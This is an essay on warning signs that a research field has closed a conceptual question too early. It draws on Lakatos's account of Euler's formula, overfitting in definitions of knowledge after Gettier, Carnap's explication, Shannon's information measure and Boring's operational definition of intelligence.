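# Warning signs of premature conceptual closure that are visible in advance

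## What premature conceptual closure is, and what a warning of it must do

Conceptual closure happens when a research community decides that a criterion or formal model has settled a question of the form "What is X?" and stops working on the question. A criterion is a stated condition meant to pick out all and only the cases of a concept. Its target is the concept or phenomenon that researchers introduced it to capture. Closure is premature when the criterion still misses cases or questions that matter to the original inquiry.

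Whether a conceptual closure was premature depends on what the inquiry was for. In 1948, for example, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed conditions for something to count as a scientific explanation. The statement to be explained must follow logically from the statements that explain it, these must include a general law that the derivation needs, and all the statements must be true. Zach, in *Conceptual Analysis in the Philosophy of Science*, notes that philosophers took some time to notice explanations within science that make no substantial use of laws. He worries that criteria of this sort, which philosophers drew up from everyday cases and introductory textbooks, can yield an account of scientific explanation in name only. The omission is serious if the aim was to learn what scientists do when they explain things, but it is hardly an omission if the aim was only a theory of deduction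 from laws. Defenders of a criterion can therefore always reply that its purpose was narrower than the critics suppose.

Closure also differs from discovery of the truth. *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), a chapter in a volume of case studies on scientific disputes, treats closure as the end of a controversy and distinguishes controversies that end in final resolution from those that end short of resolution or of truth. A debate can end because somebody found the answer or because the people who kept raising the question retired. Afterwards the two look much the same, since nobody is arguing any more. Any warning therefore has to come from how the debate went while it was still going on.

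### Error, settlement and haste

A theory can be false without being a premature closure. The steady-state theory of the universe, which Fred Hoyle and others put forward in 1948, was wrong. Astronomers found the error because they kept the question open and went on testing the theory against its rival, and most of them dropped it after the discovery of the cosmic microwave background in the mid-1960s.

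It is also not a fault in itself for people to stop asking a question. Williamson (2023) remarks in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* that the theory that blood circulates counts as verified by normal scientific standards, even though nobody has proved it by the highest conceivable ones. Physiologists lose nothing by no longer asking whether it is true.

Answers that researchers adopt for the time being are harder to classify. Gouvêa and Brigandt, in *Conceptual Change*, retell the historian Evelyn Fox Keller's account of "gene action", a metaphor that arose in the 1930s, when geneticists did not know what genes consisted of. The word "action" suggested both the purposive movement of an animal and the chemical activity of an enzyme, two ideas that do not really fit together. Keller thinks the incoherence was useful because it let geneticists work on the problems they could solve without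 worrying about the ones they could not. Biologists eventually replaced the phrase with "genetic program" and later with "gene regulation". Putting a question aside for a while is an ordinary part of research, and it seems to have done little harm here, largely because biologists returned to the question.

Psychologists use similar words for something that happens within one person. *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996) describes a "need for closure", an individual's desire for definite knowledge on an issue, with tendencies to reach an answer quickly and to hold on to it. In medicine, "premature closure" means accepting a diagnosis early and giving the alternatives little further thought. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this directly in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*. They gave 58 medical students twelve written cases, some of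 which contained a striking detail that pointed to the wrong disease, such as a past operation for prostate cancer in a patient with cirrhosis of the liver. When the detail came at the start of a case, average accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.11, against 0.27 without it, and the students spent 0.44 seconds on each word instead of 0.49. When the detail came at the end, accuracy fell to 0.17 but reading time did not change significantly. The shorter reading time is what one would expect if the students had already made up their minds. The researchers say it is not proof, because confirmation bias could produce the same pattern, and the instructions had told the students to work fast and that first impressions are often right.

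A field can close a question without this kind of haste, since every member may work patiently within the criterion for a whole career. A field full of people who jump to conclusions can keep a question open for decades, provided they jump to different ones. Al Essa and colleagues could score each student against a confirmed diagnosis, but nobody has a confirmed answer to "What is meaning?" or "What is a goal?".

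### Three cases

Verificationism was the doctrine of the logical positivists, a movement that formed around a circle of philosophers and scientists in Vienna in the 1920s. It held that a statement about the world means something only if some observation could count for or against it, and it gave logic and mathematics a separate status. This criterion of meaning ruled out much of traditional metaphysics as not worth discussing.

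Behaviourism closed the question of what psychology is about by tying the field to observable behaviour. In its strict forms, psychologists could study only what animals and people do and in what circumstances. They had to treat thoughts and feelings as patterns of behaviour or leave them out. Behaviourism was the leading approach in American psychology for several decades of the twentieth century.

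Reward-maximising models describe an agent's goals as maximising a number. They are central to reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called reward. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, stated the idea in its most general form as the reward hypothesis: all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising expected cumulative scalar reward. This quantity is the total of a single number received step by step, averaged over the ways things might turn out. Unlike verificationism and behaviourism, these models are in daily use. They are not a known failure, because researchers still disagree about whether they leave out anything important about goals.

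### Four candidate signs

Repeated patching means changing a criterion again and again, each time to deal with a particular counterexample. Suspicion of this practice comes from statistics and the philosophy of science. Williamson has recently applied it to philosophy, calling the problem overfitting, which means making a theory so flexible that it fits every known case, errors included, but fails on new cases.

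Redefining the target means changing what X is supposed to be until the criterion fits it. Imre Lakatos, who studied how mathematicians respond to counterexamples, called one form of this "monster-barring", in which a person saves a claim by redefining its terms to exclude the counterexample.

Dismissing a question as meaningless removes it from consideration without answering it. The objection to this habit goes back at least to the American pragmatists of the late nineteenth century, who held that no doctrine should permanently block inquiry into a question.

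Declining tolerance of anomalies means that researchers become less willing to record a result that does not fit and leave it unexplained. Thomas Kuhn observed in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), a historical account of how sciences change, that working scientists ordinarily live with such results for long periods, and this warning sign is the reverse of that pattern.

These ideas grew up separately, and nobody seems to have tested the four of them together.

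### What a useful warning needs

A warning sign is a feature of a research effort that people could observe at the time without knowing how the effort would end. "The criterion has had four major revisions in fifteen years" qualifies, but "the criterion was too narrow" does not, because it is a verdict on the outcome. A useful sign must also appear early enough to act on, occur in most cases of premature closure, and be rare where the closure was sound.

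Contemporaries can see a warning sign without recognizing it as one. Williamson describes a tradition of philosophers who kept adding clauses to their definitions of knowledge, causation and the like. To outsiders the growing length looked like a symptom, but the philosophers, he writes, felt they were discovering hidden complexity in ordinary concepts. Anyone could count the clauses, but the philosophers had no reason to think the count mattered.

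A sign's lead time is the interval between the date when people could first have seen it and the date when the field gave up the criterion. Ecologists also consider lead time when they try to predict abrupt changes in lakes and fisheries. *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts* judges methods by whether they can detect a coming shift and how far in advance. Lead times in intellectual history are much rougher. A field seldom gives up a criterion on a particular day, so a cautious historian would give a range of years.

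A false alarm is a case in which the sign appears although the closure was sound or harmless. The opposite failure is a bad closure with no sign. Both occur in fields that have far better data than the history of ideas. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) presents fairly simple ecological models in which the most common warning signals do not appear before a collapse. The paper adds that correct prediction requires detailed mathematical knowledge of the approaching collapse, which researchers often obtain only when it is too late. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the signals but never undergo an abrupt transition.

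A warning sign can precede every disaster and still leave people unsure what to do when it appears. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* reports that variability in prices rose before every known financial crash, but also rose strongly on seven other occasions when no crash followed. Someone who looked only at the crashes would miss these false alarms and think the sign infallible.

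Warning signs drawn only from the history of failed ideas can mislead. A historian might find many revisions in the last decades of verificationism and conclude that revision foretells collapse. If successful programmes go through just as many revisions, however, their number does not help predict collapse. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes the same problem in ecology. If researchers analyse only systems that collapsed, they may find rising indicators simply because fluctuations happened to be large near the end. The remedy is to check how often the indicators rise in systems that do not collapse.

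Comparison cases for concepts are easy to find. Between 1959 and 1963 Saul Kripke added a new parameter, a "possible world", to the formal models that logicians used for statements about necessity and possibility. He did this so that the framework could handle sentences it had not handled before. Williamson, who strongly distrusts added parameters, counts the change among the highly successful revisions. A crude warning that flagged every new parameter would have flagged this one too.

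This limits what the three cases can establish. Verificationism and behaviourism attract attention because they lost their influence, so we can use them to check whether a sign was visible and when, but not whether it separates bad closures from good ones. Reward-maximising models are better evidence in one respect, because we can record which signs they display before the outcome is known. But they are only one case, and the outcome may be a long way off.

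Knowing the outcome also biases how people read the record. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* points out that doctors reviewing old cases overestimate how probable the right diagnosis was at the time once they know what it is. Similarly, a historian who knows that a doctrine failed may see desperation in a revision that its author's colleagues considered an ordinary improvement.

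### Acting on a warning

People can heed a warning without abandoning the criterion. A funding body can keep funding a rival approach at modest cost. A textbook writer can list the questions that the criterion leaves out, so that students know about them. Researchers can also let a term keep several meanings. Taylor and Vickers (2017) report that philosophers of science now often treat important concepts, including "species", as having several distinct meanings, none of which is the correct one. A biologist who accepts this can keep using one definition of a species without claiming that it rules out the others.

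How reliable a sign must be depends on which of these responses it is meant to trigger. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* concludes that turning a warning into policy requires a comparison of costs and benefits, and a research community has to make the same comparison. A sign that is wrong half the time may still be worth heeding if the response is to write a page of unanswered questions, but it is far too unreliable to justify closing a productive laboratory. Even the mild responses have drawbacks. Funding a rival approach takes money from other work, and the geneticists of the 1930s would probably have gained little from stopping to work out exactly what they meant by "action". Listing the omitted questions is the least burdensome response, and it leaves a dated record of what people knew they were setting aside.

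## Repeated patching of a criterion against counterexamples

Researchers revise almost every criterion they use for long, and most revisions are harmless, so a single patch against a counterexample means little. A long run of patches is more worrying. One well-studied run comes from geometry, where anyone can check the counterexamples by counting.

### Euler's formula and its exceptions

In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed a relation among the numbers of corners (V), edges (E) and faces (F) of polyhedra, the solids with flat sides: V − E + F = 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, retells the later history of this formula as a classroom dialogue, with the real mathematicians in the footnotes.

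The class starts from a proof that Augustin-Louis Cauchy gave in 1811. Cauchy imagines that the polyhedron is hollow and has a rubber surface. He cuts out one face and stretches the rest flat. A cube becomes a flat network with 8 corners, 12 edges and 5 faces, and the total drops to 1, so he only has to show that the total for such a network is always 1. He draws diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total does not change. The cube's network now has 17 edges and 10 triangles, and 8 − 17 + 10 = 1. He then removes the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the total still does not change. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

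A year or so later Simon Lhuilier found exceptions. A collection of minerals in which some crystals contained others led him to consider a cube with a cubic cavity. It has twice as many vertices, edges and faces as an ordinary cube, so its total is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. He also described a solid shaped like a picture frame, which with mitred corners has a total of 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

*A Formal Approach to Lakatosian Heuristics* (2012) lists three main strategies that Lakatos found for dealing with such cases: monster-barring, exception-barring and lemma-incorporation.

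Monster-barring changes the meaning of a word. In the dialogue, a pupil called Delta insists that a polyhedron is a surface made of polygons, which turns the hollow cube into two polyhedra, one inside the other. A classmate then joins two tetrahedra along an edge, which gives V − E + F = 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. Delta replies that exactly two polygons must meet at every edge of a polyhedron. To exclude the picture frame, Delta adds that through any point in space there must be some plane whose cross-section with the polyhedron is a single polygon. Ernest de Jonquières actually proposed this last rule in 1890. Lakatos points out that it also excludes some dented solids that have no tunnel.

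Exception-barring accepts that the counterexamples are real and narrows the theorem to exclude them, without redefining "polyhedron". A cautious mathematician may say that Euler's formula holds for all polyhedra except those with cavities or tunnels, but still does not know why cavities matter or whether there are other exceptions. A more cautious one may claim the formula only for convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes, but this excludes many dented polyhedra that obey it.

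In lemma-incorporation, the mathematician looks in the proof for the step, or lemma, that fails. The hollow cube fails at the stretching step, because removing a face from the outer cube leaves the inner cube a closed box that cannot be flattened. The picture frame fails at the same step, because its surface still closes up around the tunnel after a face is removed. The mathematician therefore writes the step into the theorem as a condition, which excludes both exceptions without naming them: the formula holds for polyhedra whose surface can be stretched flat after a face is removed.

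The proof also explains why the mitred corners matter. Without them, the front and back of the frame are rings, and the count is 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, which agrees with Euler's formula by accident. The diagonal step fails for a ring because the first line drawn across it adds an edge but no new face, and this failure cancels the one caused by the tunnel. Someone who looked only at totals would have taken this frame for an ordinary case. Topologists later used the total to detect tunnels, since each additional tunnel through a solid lowers it by 2. Delta could not have learned this by redefining "polyhedron", nor could someone else have learned it by listing exceptions, because neither approach examines the proof.

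Lakatos does not treat every awkward revision as suspect, however. The triangle-removing step in Cauchy's proof needs repair because removing a triangle from the middle of the network takes away no edges or corners. Restricting the step to boundary triangles is not enough, since removing them in the wrong order can split the cube's network in two. The teacher ends up claiming only that some suitable order of removal exists. A pupil complains that the first two versions at least looked true, while the patched one does not even look plausible. The teacher answers that statements that look trivially true are usually refuted soon, and that a complicated one that has matured under criticism may be right. A suitable order does exist for flat networks of this kind, so the patched version was right.

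Lakatos later drew a related distinction for the natural sciences, in works including *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968). A series of theories is progressive if its new versions predict new facts and some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if each new version only accounts for facts that people already knew.

### Overfitting

Williamson arrives at a similar suspicion through statistics. He begins with a fact about curves. A polynomial of degree n − 1 has the form

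y = a₁xⁿ⁻¹ + a₂xⁿ⁻² + … + aₙ

and therefore has n coefficients to adjust. For any n measurements at different values of x, there is a choice of coefficients that makes the curve pass through every point exactly. Statisticians say that the model has n degrees of freedom.

Suppose that y always equals x, and a researcher measures y at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 but gets 0, 1, 2 and, by mistake, 4. The cubic y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)/6 fits all four points, including the wrong one. When a correct measurement at x = 4 arrives, the cubic misses it, so the researcher fits a new curve of degree 4, and does the same with a higher degree after each later measurement.

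| Points fitted | Degree of the curve | Next value of x | Prediction | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | −5 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 26 | 6 |

The predictions are off by 4, then 10, then 20, although only one measurement was ever wrong and the researcher fitted every known point perfectly at each stage. The line y = x misses only the bad point, by 1. That miss gives the researcher a reason to recheck the measurement at x = 3, which the flexible curves never do because they pass through every known point. This is why scientists prefer models with few degrees of freedom, even when they fit the data less closely.

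Philosophers who define a concept also have data to fit, namely people's verdicts on cases. Epistemologists, who study knowledge, have accumulated scores of imaginary cases, and a few of the standard verdicts are probably mistaken. If each of sixty verdicts had an independent 97 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be about 16 per cent.

Adding a clause to a definition is the counterpart of adding a coefficient. If a definition is too weak, it admits cases that are not instances of the concept, and its author can add a conjunct ("and also ..."). If it is too strong, it excludes cases that are instances, and the author can add a disjunct ("or else ..."). Williamson observes that strengthening a definition in one place often made it too strong elsewhere, and weakening it often made it too weak elsewhere, until philosophers were writing conjunctions of disjunctions.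 A. J. Ayer's revisions of the verification criterion of meaning ran into similar trouble.

The number of parameters or clauses is only a rough guide. Williamson notes that a sine wave, with three parameters, can fit all sorts of data if its frequency is high enough, while a harmless cubic has four. In philosophy it is often unclear what to count. Current AI models also have enormous numbers of parameters and often predict well. Williamson replies that philosophers want an intelligible theory, which successful prediction alone does not supply. This reply seems fair, but the models' success still weakens the simple rule that more parameters mean worse predictions.

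### Definitions of knowledge since 1963

The best-known series of patches in philosophy is to the definition of knowledge. On the traditional definition, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is and picked the city at random. Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, yet hardly anyone would call it knowledge.

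Michael Clark proposed a repair in the same year, requiring that the belief not rest on any false grounds. Smith's belief rests on a falsehood about Jones, so it no longer counts as knowledge. Richard Feldman answered in 1974 with a case in which every step of the reasoning is true. A colleague shows Smith the papers for a Ford and drives one to work. Smith reasons that somebody in the office has given him this evidence, which is true, and concludes that somebody in the office owns a Ford. The colleague is pretending to own one, but another person in the office does.

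In 1967, Alvin Goldman dropped justification and instead required a suitable causal connection between the fact and the belief. Brown's being in Barcelona had no such connection with Smith's belief, so the belief did not count as knowledge. But in 1976 Goldman published the case of Henry, who drives through a district full of papier-mâché barn fronts and happens to look at the one real barn. The barn causes his belief in the ordinary way, but many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn, because any of the fakes would have fooled him.

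Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson suggested in 1969 that a person knows something only if there is no true statement that would destroy their justification if they learned it. On this account Henry doesn't know, because learning about the barn fronts would undermine his confidence. But Lehrer and Paxson saw that the simple version excluded too much. Suppose you watch Tom Grabit steal a library book. Unknown to you, his mother has said that Tom was miles away and that his twin brother was in the library. She is a compulsive liar, and there is no twin. It is true that she said it, and hearing only that would shake your confidence, but you surely did know that Tom took the book. Lehrer and Paxson added restrictions to handle such cases, and their final account of what defeats a justification has four conditions.

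In 1981 Robert Nozick proposed that knowledge requires a belief that tracks the truth: if p were false, the person would not believe it, and if p were true, the person would. He had to add a clause about how the belief was formed, because a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well knows that he is, even if her family would have told her he was well had he been too ill to come. Saul Kripke then changed the barn case so that nobody in the district could build a red barn front. When Henry sees a real red barn, by Nozick's account he knows that there is a red barn in front of him, since no fake could have produced that belief, but he does not know that there is a barn.

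Williamson regards the whole tradition as overfitting and compares it to the extra circles that Ptolemaic astronomers added to the planets' orbits. That is a little unfair to Goldman and Nozick, who introduced new ideas about causes and about what would have happened otherwise, rather than just adding a clause. But the tradition kept assuming that knowledge can be defined in simpler terms. No particular definition ever won general acceptance, so if anything closed prematurely here, it was that assumption.

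The qualifications were visibly multiplying by 1969, and by 1983 Robert Shope's survey of the attempts filled a book. Williamson published his case for treating knowledge as basic, without a definition, in 2000. The warning sign therefore appeared very roughly 17 to 31 years earlier, and even this estimate is generous, because some philosophers are still looking for a definition.

### An addition that worked

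Kripke's addition of possible worlds succeeded where a simpler proposal had failed. Logicians in the 1940s and 1950s wanted exact truth conditions for sentences with "possibly" and "necessarily". In 1947 Rudolf Carnap proposed, in effect, that "possibly p" is true if p is true in some model and "necessarily p" is true if p is true in every model. This added nothing to the models themselves, but it worked poorly. Williamson notes that no system of proof can yield all and only the logical consequences that follow from it.

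Kripke put a set of worlds inside each model and evaluated sentences at each world. He also added a relation that determines which worlds are accessible from which. "Possibly p" is true at a world if p is true at some world accessible from it. By a simple count of components, this looks worse than Carnap's version, because it adds two.

The accessibility relation had a purpose, however, which was to handle different readings of "possibly" with the same device. If "possibly" means "reachable by one easy step", you may be able to get from A to B in one step and from B to C in another, but not from A to C in one. A logician therefore has to give up the principle that whatever is possibly possible is possible, which in Kripke's models means allowing the accessibility relation to be non-transitive. If "possibly" means "permitted", things can happen that are not permitted, so the logician allows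 worlds that are not accessible from themselves.

Researchers in other fields soon found uses for it. Computer scientists treat worlds as states of a machine, where one state is accessible from another if running a program can lead there. Economists use the models to represent what people know about one another's knowledge. Linguists apply them to words like "must" and "might".

In *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, Williamson contrasts this with hyperintensionalism, a family of theories that distinguish between claims even when they are true in exactly the same possible worlds. One motive is that a person can apparently be certain that furze is furze without being certain that furze is gorse, although "furze" and "gorse" name the same plant. Williamson says that the possible-worlds approach transformed its field in less than a decade, whereas hyperintensionalists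 started mainly from counterexamples and have not settled on a framework in more than three decades. *Hyperintensionality and overfitting*, a *Synthese* article, defends a version that adds a claim's topic, meaning what it is about, to its set of worlds. It argues that this version gives definite conditions for when two sentences have the same content, has wide uses in epistemology, and survives the charge of overfitting. The two sides largely agree about what would justify an extra parameter but disagree about whether topic qualifies.

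### Telling good patches from bad

A good patch has some motivation apart from the counterexample. Cauchy's stretching step was already in the proof before Lhuilier published the hollow cube, and logicians already had reasons to study permission and easy possibility. De Jonquières's rule about planes had no evident use except to exclude the picture frame. One test is whether a researcher who had never heard of the counterexample would have any reason to accept the change.

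A patched criterion should be well motivated, but it should also give correct verdicts on cases its author did not have in mind. Goldman had a good reason to look at causes, since perception and memory do seem to work through them, but his theory still gave what most people took to be the wrong verdict about Henry. Statisticians check how a model handles new cases by fitting it to part of the data and testing it on the rest, and they penalize models for extra parameters. Chicago Booth describes researchers who contend that a complex model is genuinely better if it still outperforms simpler ones after such penalties. Philosophers usually cannot hold back half of their cases, but they can write down what a new clause implies before anyone looks for counterexamples.

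If each patch removes a real fault, counterexamples should also become rarer as the patches accumulate, because the remaining faults are harder to find. Critics of the proposed definitions of knowledge instead kept finding simple new cases, sometimes before a proposal was in print. A decline doesn't show that the patches are working, though, since counterexamples also become rarer when people lose interest or the criterion claims less. Similarly, Williamson compares logicians who weaken classical logic to accommodate puzzling cases to someone who replaces a curve with a band and keeps widening it until it takes in every point, which avoids wild error but loses information.

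In an extreme case from Lakatos's dialogue on Euler's formula, a pupil suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, an idea Lakatos traces to an 1860 remark by Richard Baltzer. The formula would then be true by definition, so it could never be refuted and nobody would learn anything from it. A drop in counterexamples is therefore an improvement only if the criterion still commits its users to as much as before.

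### Rejecting the counterexample instead

The discussion so far depends on the counterexamples being sound. Brian Weatherson argued in 2003 that philosophers may have been wrong to accept Gettier's. Intuitions are sometimes mistaken, and he thought they deserve particular suspicion when respecting them means replacing a simple, systematic and largely successful theory with a complicated one. On this view, philosophers should have kept the traditional definition and tried to explain why Gettier's cases mislead nearly everyone.

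Williamson takes the suggestion seriously, since a method that drops a theory at the first apparent counterexample can lose a true theory to a single mistake. But he makes four demands on anyone who defends the old definition in this way. The defender must

- identify the heuristic, or mental shortcut, that leads people astray;
- give independent evidence that people use it;
- show how it produces the verdict that Smith does not know; and
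- explain why the word "know" still refers to justified true belief, when it could refer to something closer to the heuristic that is absent in Gettier's cases.

He knows of no promising attempt to meet any of them. The demands also distinguish this strategy from monster-barring. Delta excluded the hollow cube by changing the meaning of "polyhedron", whereas a defender who met all four demands would keep the meaning of "know" unchanged and explain a mistake.

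Williamson also denies that the traditional definition is the simple, natural theory that its defenders want to save. The argument starts with any true statement p and any false statement q that someone is justified in believing. Then "p or q" is true, and if justification carries over from q to "p or q", the person is justified in believing that too. By the traditional definition, the person knows "p or q", whatever p is about. Gettier's example with the Ford and Barcelona has this form. Weatherson needs justified true belief to be a fairly natural category, and this result is a serious reason to doubt that it is, although the result depends on the assumption that justification carries over.

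Elsewhere Williamson rejects apparent counterexamples himself. He thinks that people judge "if" sentences by a shortcut that is implicitly inconsistent, so no theory of "if" could fit all their judgments. Greco (2025), reviewing Williamson's *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024) for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, calls him a paradigmatic "bullet biter", a philosopher who accepts strange consequences for the sake of a principle. One such consequence is that a single hair marks the boundary between being bald and not being bald.

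Greco's companion essay, *Biting Bullets*, gives an example of what a theorist can gain by refusing to patch. A standard model represents a person's beliefs as the set of possibilities they have not ruled out. For the roll of a fair die, there are six. If the person learns that the result is prime, only 2, 3 and 5 remain, each with probability 1/3, and these probabilities determine which bets the person should accept. The model cannot represent someone who is unsure whether 4 is prime. One can patch it by giving every number a prime version and a non-prime version, for twelve possibilities in total. But then learning that the result is prime no longer implies anything about which number came up, and the modeller has to specify each change of belief by hand. Greco would rather keep the simple model and admit that it leaves out some real mistakes.

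In the comments on *Williamson "the bullet-biter"*, a post by Leiter (2025) about the review, one reader objects that linguists can usually recognize a slip of the tongue as a departure from competent speech, whereas a stable pattern in how competent speakers use a word is something a theory of meaning ought to explain. A reader of Greco's essay adds that a rigid theory with a precise boundary that nobody can locate is just as useless as one flexible enough to fit anything. These objections are strongest when nobody has identified a shortcut that would explain the pattern, because a theorist who refuses to patch then has no better evidence that the data are mistaken than the theory's failure to fit them.

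## Redefining the target to fit the formalism

A theorist whose criterion does not fit its target can repair the criterion, dispute the counterexamples, or change the target. Monster-barring changes the target on a small scale, by redefining "polyhedron" to exclude one counterexample at a time. A whole field can do the same when it gives an everyday word such as "information" or "intelligence" an exact new meaning and continues its work as before. This is often good science, and Rudolf Carnap described the practice at length and recommended it.

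### Explication

Carnap called the practice explication. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains, a person begins with a concept that is too vague for some purpose, uses examples to make clear which use of it is at issue, and then replaces it with a more exact one. The logician Alfred Tarski, for instance, defined "true" as it applies to sentences and did not try to cover true friends. Carnap had four requirements, all of them matters of degree. The new concept should

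- be similar enough to the old one to take its place in most cases;
- be exact, with explicit rules for its use;
- be fruitful, meaning that researchers can state many general laws or theorems with it; and
- be as simple as the other three requirements allow.

In one of his examples, Carnap replaces "warmer", which people judge by feel, with "temperature". Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, checks this example against each of Carnap's requirements. Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature, thermometers supply exact rules, temperature appears in the gas laws, and both the rules and the laws are simple.

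A new concept can be less similar to the old one if it is more fruitful. People once counted whales as fish, and biologists stopped because a category without whales was more useful to them. Carnap did not regard the whale as a counterexample to the new concept. He also thought that no explication is the correct one, and that explications are only more or less suitable for a purpose. A critic therefore has to argue about the purpose, because a case where the old and new concepts differ is not enough to refute an explication.

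### Strawson's objection

In 1963 the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that to lay down rules for exact scientific concepts is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". Pinder illustrates the objection with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to say that only Jessica or only Luke is wrong. So the plate seems to be neither warm nor cold, which is hard to believe.

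If they talk about temperature instead, the puzzle disappears, because a thermometer can show that at least one of them misjudged it. But this doesn't explain why it was so tempting to say that neither was wrong about the warmth. Pinder adds that the objection applies only when the new concept replaces the old one. A physicist who uses "temperature" at work but keeps the word "warm" can still state the puzzle and try to solve it.

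Carnap replied that a natural language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes but too crude for some. He argued that a bacteriologist who uses a microtome, a machine for cutting very thin slices, is not evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. The philosopher Patrick Maher answered that the bacteriologist's problem did not concern the pocketknife, whereas Strawson was describing people who want to understand the pocketknife itself.

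Carnap also held that many traditional problems arise only from the vagueness of ordinary language, so that nothing is lost when they disappear. That may be true of some of them, but it has to be shown case by case. A question can also disappear because the new vocabulary has no words for it, and the disappearance looks the same either way.

Strawson's objection is strong only when the inquiry was about the old concept. It is weak against the definition of "planet" that astronomers adopted in 2006, which excluded Pluto. They wanted a principled classification of the bodies that orbit the sun, and hardly anyone had been asking them to explain the everyday idea of a planet.

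### Narrowing, replacement and substitution

A field can give an old word an exact new meaning in three ways. In an announced narrowing, researchers say they will study only part of the old target. In a replacement, they argue that the new concept is better than the old one for some purpose, as biologists could when they stopped counting whales as fish. In a substitution, they establish something about the new concept and count it as a result about the old one, without arguing that it carries over. Substitution is the warning sign, because it makes an open question look answered.

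People can substitute one concept for another without noticing. In 1950 Carnap set out to make precise what scientists mean when they say that evidence confirms a hypothesis. They may mean that the evidence makes the hypothesis highly probable, or only that it makes the hypothesis more probable than before. Evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability from 1 to 10 per cent confirms it only in the second sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Carnap later admitted he had not distinguished the two senses in parts of his first edition.

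It matters whether "confirms" means "makes more probable" or "makes highly probable". Learning that it rained in Paris makes the statement "it rained in Paris and the moon is made of cheese" slightly more probable, because this rules out one way the statement could be false. Evidence that makes a combined statement highly probable also makes each of its parts highly probable. Anyone who uses "confirms" in both senses will conclude that rain in Paris confirms that the moon is made of cheese. The same reasoning implies that almost any observation confirms almost any hypothesis, a paradox that Hempel pointed out in 1945.

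### Information

On the first page of *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the engineer Claude Shannon (1948) grants that messages often have meaning but calls this "irrelevant to the engineering problem". A telephone line has to work for whatever people choose to say on it. The engineer is concerned with how many messages they could have chosen, and Shannon measures information by the logarithm of that number. A teletype with 32 equally likely symbols conveys log₂ 32 = 5 bits per symbol.

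Shannon defends the logarithm on grounds close to Carnap's requirements. The logarithm is useful in engineering, makes the mathematics easier, and agrees with intuition. For example, two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one. If one card can be in N states, two cards can be in N² states, and log N² is 2 log N.

The measure also departs from ordinary usage in other ways. In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, Weaver warns that a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can contain exactly the same amount of information in Shannon's sense. Shannon produced strings of words by copying how often one English word follows another. One string included "attack on an English writer that the character of this". He claimed that it resembled English, which it does, but not that it meant anything.

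Psychologists, economists and biologists soon took up the theory. In *The Bandwagon*, Shannon (1956) called some of this work promising but warned that applying the theory in other fields was "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain". If a human being sometimes acts like an ideal decoder, he wrote, that is an experimental fact and must be tested in many situations. Shannon himself had announced that the theory used a narrower concept of information, and eight years later he was still trying to stop others from substituting it for the ordinary one.

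### Intelligence

The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) that "intelligence is what the tests test". This is an operational definition, which defines a concept by how it is measured. The physicist Percy Bridgman generalized the idea in 1927, proposing that a concept means nothing more than the corresponding set of operations. Taken strictly, this means that length measured with a ruler and length measured with light are different concepts. Two intelligence tests would likewise define two intelligences, and it would make no sense to ask which test was more accurate.

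Boring did not go that far. People who did well on one intelligence test tended to do well on another, and he took this as evidence of a common factor behind the scores. The tests could have disagreed, so this was a real finding. He also called his definition narrow, wished psychologists had chosen a more technical word, and expected later observations to extend the definition. He said the tests left out many special abilities. The army had competent surgeons with low scores, and an average "mental age" of fourteen did not mean the mind stops growing at fourteen.

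Boring was less careful with people who complained that the tests penalised slow but accurate workers. He replied that intelligence is like power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, that slow workers have less of it, and that whatever else they are good at is a special ability, "which is not intelligence as the tests test it". But he had just said that most of the tests were timed. The test makers had chosen to test speed, and the complaint was that they had given it too much weight. If they had written untimed puzzles, the same argument would have made speed the special ability.

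The journalist Walter Lippmann had already attacked the testers in a series of articles. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, Lippmann (1922) denied that a test measures intelligence as a ruler measures length, because people have learned to isolate length in things as different as bricks and soldiers, but not intelligence. Two weeks later, in *The Abuse Of The Tests*, Lippmann (1922) accused the testers of claiming to measure intelligence itself and to have found it hereditary. The charge does not fit Boring well, since he thought heredity needed more research. If it was true of other psychologists, they replaced the target with what the tests measured, while Boring used the same tests and only narrowed it.

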